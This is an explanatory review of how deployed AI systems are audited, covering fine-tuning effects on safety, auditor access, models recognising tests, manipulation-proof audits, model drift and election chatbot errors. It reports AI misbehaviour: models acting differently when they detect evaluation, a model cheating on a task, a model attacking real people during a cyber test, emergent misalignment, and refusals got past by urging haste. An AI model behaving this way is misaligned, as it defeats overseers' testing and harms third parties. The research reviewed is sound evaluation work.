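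Changing the data was not simple either. Balancing the numbers of men's and women's biographies in each occupation did not help, but it did help to remove 75 words closely related to gender, including words that were not pronouns. The same difficulty applies to the employer's screener, because it was trained on recruiters' past scores. Even if a provider reports that the original model is fair, the employer still knows little about what the screener has learned from those recruiters.

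Finally, BERT dates from 2018 and was trained to fill in missing words, while the Apple team tested newer models that can follow instructions. The older studies also mostly used fine-tuning and the newer ones mostly used prompting, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models themselves.

The clinic, which adapts its model with a prompt and some leaflets, can use a provider's bias tests as a list of problems to look for. The employer can too, but it has more reason to expect problems that are not on the list. Neither can assume that the provider's figures apply to its own system.

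### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the deployer's task. Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, and auditors measure how reliably the models refuse. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new training examples contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues regard this as a critical failure because most well-meaning developers probably don't know they are releasing a less safe model.

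Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and gave it no other instruction. The model then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity.

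*A Calibrated Instrument* also reports new experiments in which researchers fine-tuned two models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from 0% to 100%. Fine-tuning on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Correct advice had a far smaller effect.

A responsible company would not choose harmful advice as training material, so these experiments do not show how often the problem occurs in practice. But a company might fine-tune a model on its old code without knowing the code was full of security holes. An auditor who checked only the code the fine-tuned model wrote could find security holes in it and still miss a change in how the model answered other questions.

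### Ordinary fine-tuning

Most deployers fine-tune on reasonable data for a legitimate purpose, and the newest results on this kind of fine-tuning are mixed. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared general models with medical versions of them on high-risk medical questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an unsafe-response rate of 1.6%. The rate was 61.2% for one medical version, UltraMedical, and 4.8% for another. A report on the original model would have given both developers the same 1.6% figure, which was roughly right for the second version but far too low for UltraMedical.

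Even a safety result for the fine-tuned model may not carry over to another test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from, while three other medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe. The two studies may have used different versions of UltraMedical. Their tests also differed, since one used risky medical questions and the other involved controlling a robot that attends to patients.

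The subject of the training data also doesn't reliably predict how fine-tuning will affect a model's safety test results. *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned several models on harmless data from different fields and measured how often they refused requests on seven safety tests. Refusal rates often changed, by as much as 64.5 percentage points, but the effect varied with both the model and the field. For example, training on code made almost no difference to one model but affected others. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. *SafeTune* recommends testing every version a company deploys.

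Fine-tuning may cause these changes by making models more compliant without making them worse at recognising danger. *DataShield* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that harmful and harmless requests remained clearly distinguishable after fine-tuning, although the models complied with harmful ones more often. An auditor who tested only whether a model could identify a harmful request might therefore miss the increase in compliance.

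### When the safety test is wrong

Some of the apparent damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safety comes from how researchers measure it. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five ordinary datasets, including school mathematics, science questions and reading comprehension. The models had between 1 billion and 8 billion weights, small enough for a company to fine-tune cheaply. After each of five passes through the data, they tested how well the model did its new task and gave it 1,840 unsafe requests from four existing collections.

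Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then improved. By the last pass, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than at the start. The two largest were about as safe as before, and the fourth had become safer. The last pass usually gave the best results on the new task, so a company would be most likely to use that version. *SafeTune* measured its models after a single pass, which may partly explain why it found such large changes.

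Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a fault in how safety was judged. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often answered a dangerous request with a single letter, which is useless to someone who wants to do harm. Llama Guard, a widely used program for judging safety, still marked many of these replies as unsafe, so it counted the models' lost ability to answer properly as a loss of safety.

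Programs that judge a model's answers can disagree even when the answers make sense. One program in the study looked for harmful content, while another checked whether the model had complied with the request. A reply that politely explains why a plan is dangerous could pass the first check and fail the second. The two programs' results did not consistently agree on the effects of fine-tuning, and the choice of questions could also change the conclusion. Fraser and colleagues had already found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up led to surprisingly different safety results.

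Deployers who repeat the provider's safety tests should therefore read some of the answers as well as the score. They should also use the same questions, settings and judge before and after fine-tuning, since otherwise a change in the score might come from a change in the test.

### Thousands of versions

Testing each adapted model separately is a large job. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that other people had derived from four small open-weight models. Asking each one the 1,840 questions that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used would produce about 5 million answers. Automated judges could grade that many, but people would still have to check for mistakes like the single-letter answers.

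*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that every model come with a safety card stating that its test results apply only to that release. Anyone who fine-tunes the model and passes it on would have to update the card or replace it with new results. The card would warn the employer not to rely on the provider's tests for its own screener. Someone would still have to pay for new tests, and the card includes a statement that it cannot ensure a model stays safe as people modify and redistribute it.

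## What auditors can see, and whether systems behave the same when tested

The experiments described so far mostly assumed that a model gives testers the same answers as anyone else. The retailer's hiring records came from real use, so this was hardly a concern there. An auditor of a language model usually has to write and submit the questions, and both the model and the company that runs it may respond differently to a test. Whether the auditor would notice depends largely on how much the company lets the auditor see.

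### How much access an audit needs

At the start of 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of leading commercial models consisted mainly of asking questions and reading the answers. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter and cannot examine components separately. If the clinic's assistant won't name a dose, a black-box auditor can't tell whether the model declined or the filter blocked its reply, which will matter if the clinic changes the filter.

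White-box access would let the auditor calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, and so search for failures much more efficiently than by trial and error. An auditor who can also inspect the training data can check whether it contains the test questions. If it does, a high score may reflect memorisation. The developer's own test results would show which areas still need attention.

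Cen and Alur are more concerned with the drawbacks of giving auditors access. Black-box testing does not require a company to reveal trade secrets, and it is cheap enough to repeat continually. The same test still works after the company changes its training methods, and it can include situations that have not yet arisen. The evidence is also easier to attribute, because a bad answer definitely came from the system, whereas a flaw in the training data may not affect the model. They accept that such an audit cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that it may not provide the evidence an injured person needs in court.

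Cen and Alur treat the audit as a statistical test to decide how much more access an auditor needs. The auditor starts with a presumption, for example that the CV screener selects men and women at equal rates, and sets an acceptable risk of rejecting it wrongly. The auditor can then use statistics to work out what evidence is necessary. As in a court, whoever wants to overturn the presumption has the burden of proof. This approach suits the employer's screener because the auditor can state the presumption as a number. It helps less with faults nobody has thought of, because there is no hypothesis to test.

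Both sides hold that auditors need to query the system and that queries are sometimes not enough, so they are closer than the title *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* suggests. They differ mainly over how often an auditor should get more access. Companies' fear of theft need not rule out deeper access, because Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. They also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, since otherwise readers can't tell whether an auditor looked for a problem and found nothing or was unable to look.

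### What outside auditors could see in 2026

Access still varied widely in late 2026, even for the same auditor at the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) solely on Anthropic's internal report. They call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. Such reviewers can check whether the company's reasoning is coherent, but they have to accept its evidence without verifying it.

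METR has since received much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. According to METR, much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check how METR chose between them.

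Most researchers have roughly the same access as customers. They rarely see real conversations, which, as OpenAI notes, developers usually can't share because they are private. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all.

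### Answers that depend on who is asking

Software often sends a model information that identifies the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the user's account email address in the text it sends to the model. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, tested whether such information affects models' answers.

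They used 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. For each identity they gave Claude models the same four tasks, with 100 items per task:

- choose what to do in an ethical dilemma, then state how confident it is that it would really act that way
- estimate its chance of solving a hard problem
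- grade another assistant's answer out of 10
- respond to a request that might or might not be harmful

On average the differences were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude's confidence in its own choices was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, and its estimate of its chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower. Its grades were 0.11 of a point lower. On the borderline requests, it reasoned before answering 10 percentage points more often. Invented employees of the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer's name alone had some effect.

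Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. But Claude treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was suspicious 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often. It is therefore fair to say that Claude's confidence and grading were more cautious with AI researchers on average, but not that it handled every person's requests more cautiously.

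Other models behaved similarly. Of 24 models from six families, 22 expressed less confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. But when Zhong and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with all 280 identities on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Askell had only the 45th-largest effect, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest.

An auditor who tests the clinic's assistant under a real name and a research institute's address might therefore get slightly different answers than patients do. A shift of one or two points would not overturn most findings, and two of the four tasks measured Claude's predictions about its behavior rather than the behavior itself. The auditor can also easily check for the effect by repeating the questions under ordinary identities, as researchers do when they vary the names on matched CVs.

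Reading the model's reasoning is a less reliable check. Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of 14,066 trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. Zhong and colleagues could see only summaries of that reasoning, so the true rates may be higher. Still, in a related experiment, an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned the user in 30% of cases, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, even though their answers still shifted.

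### Recognising a test

A model may also respond to signs that the whole situation is artificial. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by MATS and Apollo Research, which found that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish tests from real use almost as well as people could. The models also tended to overestimate how likely a test was. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its evaluators to be honest about what was happening during a test they called "somewhat clumsy". *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

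The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved differently in any case. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is. The figure also needs a comparison with real use, because a model that raised the possibility just as often with real users would not be distinguishing tests from real use. Even a model that correctly recognises a test may behave as it would have otherwise. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this consistency "evaluation invariance", as distinct from evaluation awareness.

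Models that recognise they are being tested do not always behave well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 during the part of its training meant to improve its abilities. The share of alignment tests in which its reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%, yet in many of the tests the rate of bad behaviour stayed high or increased. A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what counts as passing, for example by concluding that it should obey a dangerous instruction it was supposed to refuse.

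Anthropic has its own measure for Mythos 5.2, based partly on the model's internal activity. According to cheema, the company found that recognizing a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This is closer to what an auditor needs than the 96% figure, but it does not show whether the choices became better or worse. cheema complains that Anthropic's published results barely estimate this or the size of the change.

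### What would show a change in behaviour

To test whether suspicion changes a model's behaviour, it is better to run the same model on the same task twice and change only the evidence that it is a test than to compare runs in which the model mentioned a test with those in which it did not. In that comparison, an odd detail in a scenario could both arouse suspicion and affect the model's behaviour for some other reason. There may also be too few runs to compare. If the model mentions a test in 96% of runs, a hundred runs would include about four in which it does not.

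Auditors can check whether a model behaves differently when tested by adding a sentence that tells it that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while the earlier Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier work, so it doesn't show how Fable 5.2 behaves in general. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, detecting a drop as large as Fable 5.2's takes about 31 runs of each version, while detecting a change from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140.

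OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study of how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose moved success rates substantially, and giving it an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the opposite direction.

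Hsu and Arnesen also compared six models' test results with their decisions in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose, which suggests that misunderstanding the test was part of the problem. A safety test can therefore make a system look worse than it is, although some of the gap may come from differences between the tests and the real situations.

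Adding a sentence shows the effect of an explicit announcement, but not what a model would do if it had no suspicion at all. To study that, researchers with white-box access can dampen the internal activity associated with recognising a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of one such experiment on a Claude model, where the dampening led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". The altered model still behaved better than an unaltered Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random alterations had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably does not explain the increases. This is a good argument for Casper and colleagues' position, because an auditor who can only ask questions could not have run the experiment.

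Another approach is to make the test look like real use, as Williams and colleagues did by having a new model continue real ChatGPT conversations. Chiodo thinks auditors must find ways to sample a model's behaviour when nothing suggests that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real interactions does not let auditors anticipate problems before they happen.

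Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss bad behaviour because the model's reasoning described the situation as a simulation. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

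### When the provider may be dishonest

A provider could also deliberately give auditors better answers than customers get. Companies usually know when an official audit is happening, and a black-box auditor sees only what the company returns. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent outside language models, a Reuters report that Meta removed scam advertisements that Japanese regulators were likely to find instead of filtering such advertisements systematically.

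Audits of fairness are especially fragile because they reduce many decisions to one number. Suppose that an auditor sends 200 men's CVs and 200 women's to the employer's screener. Godinot and colleagues calculate that changing just two of the 400 answers can be enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. To catch this, the auditor can include some check questions whose true answers are already known, for example because the auditor has asked them through the public service. The chance that at least one check exposes the manipulation is

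1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

- n is the number of questions in the audit, here 400.
- m is the number of answers the provider changes, here 2.
- k is the number of check questions, say 20.
- q is the chance that the provider cannot tell a check question from the others. If it never can, q is 1.

With these numbers, the auditor has a 9.5% chance of catching the provider. If the provider had to change 40 answers, the chance would be 88%. Godinot and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that forces a dishonest provider to change more answers.

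The auditor and the provider first agree on a much longer list of cases, perhaps 4,000 CVs. The provider runs its screener on all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the full set of answers. The auditor then retrieves the answers for 400 of the cases, using an encryption method that prevents the provider from learning which ones. A version of the method also lets the auditor verify that the answers match the digest, so the provider can't change them after sending it.

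Because the provider doesn't know which 400 answers count, two well-chosen changes aren't enough. Godinot and colleagues prove that it has to change substantially more answers across the long list to fake the same result, so the auditor is more likely to catch it with a check question. The auditor doesn't need to see the model's weights, and the provider doesn't have to modify the model. The main extra work is running the system on more cases.

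"Manipulation-proof" is a strong name for a procedure that makes cheating harder to hide but not impossible. The procedure also assumes that a regulator can compel the provider to take part. Encryption alone can't show that the answers came from the system customers use. Only the check questions can, so the auditor needs enough of them, with reliable answers, and the provider must be unable to identify them.

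Godinot and colleagues present the method for yes-or-no decisions and a comparison between two groups, though they discuss extending it. It would suit the employer's screener better than the clinic's assistant. A language model can give the same patient two different replies without any tampering, so a mismatch with the reply on file would not prove tampering. The procedure also guards against a dishonest company but not against a model that recognises tests. If all 4,000 cases look artificial, the model may treat every one as a test, and hiding which 400 the auditor chose would make no difference.

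## Studies of deployed models that change after an audit

An audit report can go out of date even when the provider is honest and the model behaves the same way for auditors as for other users. The provider may change or withdraw the model, and the deployer may find out late or not at all. The retailer's hiring software came reasonably close to having a fixed version and one organisation in charge of it, but a model that runs on the provider's computers and is used by deployers over the internet may have neither.

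In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and again in June, and found that a model's answers to maths problems, programming tasks and sensitive questions could change considerably in those three months. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. A later study of 18 biases in managers' decisions found GPT-3.5's answers largely consistent between an early and a late version, so how much a model appears to change depends partly on what researchers measure. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) pointed out that neither study examined how such changes affect an audit that somebody already relies on, and ran an experiment to test this.

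### A simulated venture fund

In the experiment, a language model does the work of a venture capital fund. It reads a start-up's pitch and a short profile of the founder, decides whether to invest, and names an amount in euros. The founders differ only in name and university. Each of the 36 names signals a gender and one of six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma). Three of the six universities are highly prestigious (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three are less so (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing every name with every university gives 216 profiles. Each model assesses every profile 25 times, so one run takes 5,400 requests.

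Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, all on the same pitch for a language-learning tool. In October 2026, six models assessed that pitch and five other pitches from fields such as logistics and health. The three rounds totaled 248,400 calls over 13 months.

The main measure is the elite premium, how much more a model invests in founders from the prestigious universities. To compare models that invest different sums, Facchini divided the difference between the two groups' average amounts by the standard deviation of the amounts. Statisticians call the result *d*, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect. The premium may be fair, since education is not a protected characteristic and investors may have economic reasons to value it. It suited the experiment because it was large and appeared in all the models, so changes would be easy to see.

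### One year later

Only one of the four models from 2025 could still be accessed the same way a year later. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, a hosting company, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used to access it. A fund using any of these three would have had to switch, and its audit would have described a model it no longer used.

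OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same dated name, and the prompts were identical in both years. The elite premium had fallen from a *d* of 0.47 to 0.37, or from roughly €17,000 per founder to €13,000. In 2025, the model had also given founders with French names more than those with White American names, but that difference had disappeared. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite premium was nearly unchanged at 0.38.

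The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is weaker than these figures suggest. The drop in the elite premium is statistically significant if each of the 5,400 calls counts as an independent observation. But the calls use only 36 names, and any quirk in how a model responds to a name recurs in all 150 calls that contain it. Once the calculation allows for this and for the number of effects tested, no single change is significant, including the drop in the elite premium. A joint test of nine effects still indicates that the overall pattern changed (p = 0.005), but it uses a standard formula that can produce p-values that are too small with so few names.

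The software used in 2025 did not record which model had answered, and no billing record for GPT-4.1 survives from that month, so the program code is the only evidence that the answers came from GPT-4.1. The model probably changed, but the experiment can't establish why or exactly how much.

Two newer models changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 did in a year. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 although the model's name stayed the same, and this change held up under the stricter calculation. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run, and Facchini treats the model as unstable. Each model had only one repeat, so nobody knows how much the results normally vary between runs.

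In 2026, the fund could still rely on the 2025 audit for some purposes but not others. GPT-4.1 still favoured graduates of elite universities, but by less than before. If the fund had subtracted €17,000 from every such founder's award to correct for the bias, it would have been overcorrecting.

### How providers change a model

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit can stop describing the model offered under a given name. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by altering the safety filters, default settings or computing infrastructure. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it returned Claude Fable 5 to service with the same weights and a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider removes or replaces the model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, while keeping the old name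 available.

A deployer can't tell product drift from version drift by the answers alone. Providers usually publish the date of product drift in a list of changes or retirements, but version drift often has no published date. OpenAI's documentation says that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and that these changes can alter a model's output, but it doesn't list the dates.

Facchini read the public documentation, policies and contract terms of six companies to find out how much warning deployers get. The companies' stated notice periods for ordinary, generally available models range from zero to six months.

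| Company | Stated notice before retiring a model | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from one service in May 2026 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

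In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, the company gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the standard contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay stable, and the notice periods are in documentation that the companies can edit. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

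Notice of a model change only needs to last long enough to audit the replacement and, if necessary, find another model. Three months may be enough for a fund that has kept its test ready. A redirect on three days' notice leaves much less time, and an unannounced change to a filter leaves none. Facchini stresses that no notice period covers the year between the two GPT-4.1 audits, which is also how long a New York employer may rely on a hiring audit, but notice doesn't need to last that long.

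### The bias outlasted the models

All the models favoured the same groups of founders, even as new models replaced old ones. On the original pitch, the elite premium was positive in all 16 runs, which covered ten models from five providers. Women also received more than men in all 16 runs, consistent with the higher ratings for women in Gaebler and colleagues' hiring audit.

The preference held across different businesses too. In October 2026, six models each assessed six pitches, and the premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. For the other five models, the premium varied between pitches by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7, which is more than GPT-4.1's premium changed in a year. A fund that moved from climate technology to health might therefore have as much reason to repeat its audit as one whose provider had changed something.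 But every model saw the pitches in the same order, so some of the variation may come from changes during the run.

An auditor who knew in 2025 that all four models favoured elite universities could have predicted that their successors would too. Facchini concludes that auditors should test whole classes of models instead of single models. Facchini attributes the shared preference to providers training on similar text, which reflects investors' past habits. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

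This finding is part of Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring, in which how long audit evidence stays useful depends on whether the property belongs to one model or a whole class, and whether the organisation accountable for the system also controls changes to it. When models share a bias and the provider controls changes, the bias persists but the evidence about any particular model expires. A deployer that downloads a model's weights and runs them itself decides when the model changes, so a conventional audit can stay useful for longer. The experiment covers only a shared bias under provider control. Facchini developed the theory after the first two rounds, and so describes them as a consistency check, not a confirmatory test.

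Knowing the direction of a bias is not enough to correct it, as the sizes show:

| Provider | Earlier model | Premium | *d* | Successor | Premium | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (September 2026) | €12,966 | 0.37 | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 | 0.34 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 | 0.42 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | €31,421 | 0.24 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | €75,055 | 0.77 |
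| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 | €24,084 | 0.23 | Mistral Large 2512 | €19,691 | 0.51 |

The two measures can change in opposite directions. Mistral's *d* more than doubled even though the gap in euros shrank, because the newer model's awards varied much less overall. Only DeepSeek's change in the premium is clearly significant after correction for all the comparisons. Every pair except OpenAI's also compares a 2025 run with a 2026 run, so other changes over the year between them may have contributed.

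The newer DeepSeek model favored founders from elite universities more than the older one did when deciding whom to fund, but less when deciding how much to give them. The gap in funding decisions grew from 7 percentage points to 33, because the newer model funded founders from elite universities about 91% of the time, up from 62%, while the rate for other founders barely moved from about 56%. Among funded founders, the gap in amounts fell from about €30,000 to about €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have missed the wider gap in decisions and reported an improvement.

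The case for auditing classes of models is good for this bias, but it rests on a bias that Facchini selected because all the models were likely to share it. The preference for French names did not last even in GPT-4.1. The sample is also small. Even if the ten models were a random sample of all such models, the result would be compatible with about a quarter of the class lacking the preference. A class audit is therefore more useful for deciding which faults to look for than which ones to skip. For example, the fund would still need to test an eleventh model for bias against women even if the ten earlier ones had shown none.

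### A dispute over the wrong chatbot

Two people can also get different answers from the same model on the same day because they use it through different products. This became an issue before the American midterm elections in November 2026, when McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results of Dewey Square Group's tests of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. ChatGPT gave wrong answers one time in ten, and Claude one time in three.

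Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the research used its API, the interface other companies' software uses to reach the model. The testers said they had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the web and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on its own website, Claude.ai. A banner there directs people who ask about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a non-partisan service with current information. Claude can also search the web when that function is on, which lets it find information newer than its training data. A newspaper that built a voter guide on the API would have to set up its own equivalents.

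But some of these safeguards would not have prevented the errors. An instruction to be neutral does not correct a wrong registration deadline, and a banner leaves the wrong date in the answer, even if it gives the voter a way to check. Web search is the most likely to help. The testers' comparison could show whether the safeguards reduce errors if they published the figures for both routes. If the website's safeguards cut the error rate from 33% to 20%, for instance, about 177 answers from each route would usually be enough to detect the difference.

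A difference between the website's and the API's results would not mean that one of them was wrong, since the website's error rate matters to people who use Claude.ai and the API's matters to the newspaper's readers. In 2024 Meta complained that an election study had "analyzed the wrong Meta product", according to Quartz, because the researchers had tested Llama 2, a model for developers. An auditor can avoid this argument by stating which product, settings and access route the result covers.

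Anthropic had published much better figures in April. Two Claude models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election prompts. The prompts tested whether the models refused harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and helped with legitimate ones. The two sets of results are compatible because a model can pass that test and still get a deadline wrong.

Refusals were also less firm than an audit that asked each chatbot once would show. NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for in New York, and all five declined at first. Its testers got past most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts all but Google's Gemini had produced lists of candidates.

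The products changed during the month of the test. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that by 20 October, ChatGPT was drawing on official voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that Claude would gain a similar feature later in October. An error rate averaged over the month may therefore mix answers from before and after these changes. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* describes a clearer case. Around 2 February 2026, partway through the study, Google AI began to replace its written summaries with lists of links, and did so more for election questions than for others. This left the researchers with less of the prose their study was designed to judge.

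Some changes after an audit are what the auditor wants. In 2024 AlgorithmWatch told companies that their chatbots had given faulty answers about two German state elections, then tested a third election three weeks later. Only Microsoft's answers had changed.

The questions people ask also change. Anthropic told NPR that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in a sample from late September. On Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), up from about 0.51% in the sample that EconoTimes reported in October. The 0.01% figure is not directly comparable with the other two because it covers a narrower category. But Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests,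 such as judicial races, so the September figure may be a poor guide to Election Day.

### Who depends on whom

A single change by a provider can affect many audits. Suppose 50 software vendors build hiring tools on one model and each sells to 200 employers. If the provider starts serving a successor under the same model name, 10,000 employers may have audits of a system they no longer use. The provider knows which vendors have accounts but not which employers they serve, so it notifies the vendors, and an employer may never hear of the change.

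Nobody has a reliable count of how many products depend on any one model. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, have made the most ambitious attempt to trace connections between organisations. They started with 36 model providers, searched the web for each month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after excluding those rarely mentioned in the documents.

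These figures show how large the network is but not how many deployers there are, because they include chipmakers, investors and universities. Cen and colleagues mapped organisations rather than products, and relied mostly on news articles, press releases and company blogs. These sources leave out private deals and cover the large providers best. A clinic that adds a chatbot to its website without announcing it would probably not appear. An auditor could use the map to identify a provider's publicly known customers, but not to warn everyone whose audit a model change had affected.

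Control can also be divided among more than two parties. In the venture fund experiment, DeepSeek trained one of the models, but Together AI hosted it and removed it from the service. A fund that watched only DeepSeek's announcements could have missed the removal.

### Keeping the evidence current

Facchini recommends that every answer carry a record of the model the deployer requested, the model that responded, and a fingerprint (a code that identifies the set-up behind the answer). Deployers would then not need to check Google's website to learn that Google had redirected their requests. Deployers should also keep their own prompts and scoring rules. Facchini could rule out a prompt change as the cause of GPT-4.1's new results only because the exact 2025 prompt had survived.

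A model's name is not enough to tell whether the model has changed since an audit. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same name in September and October, even though its elite premium rose. A fingerprint would help only if providers updated it whenever they changed a filter or setting, and deployers would have to trust them to do so.

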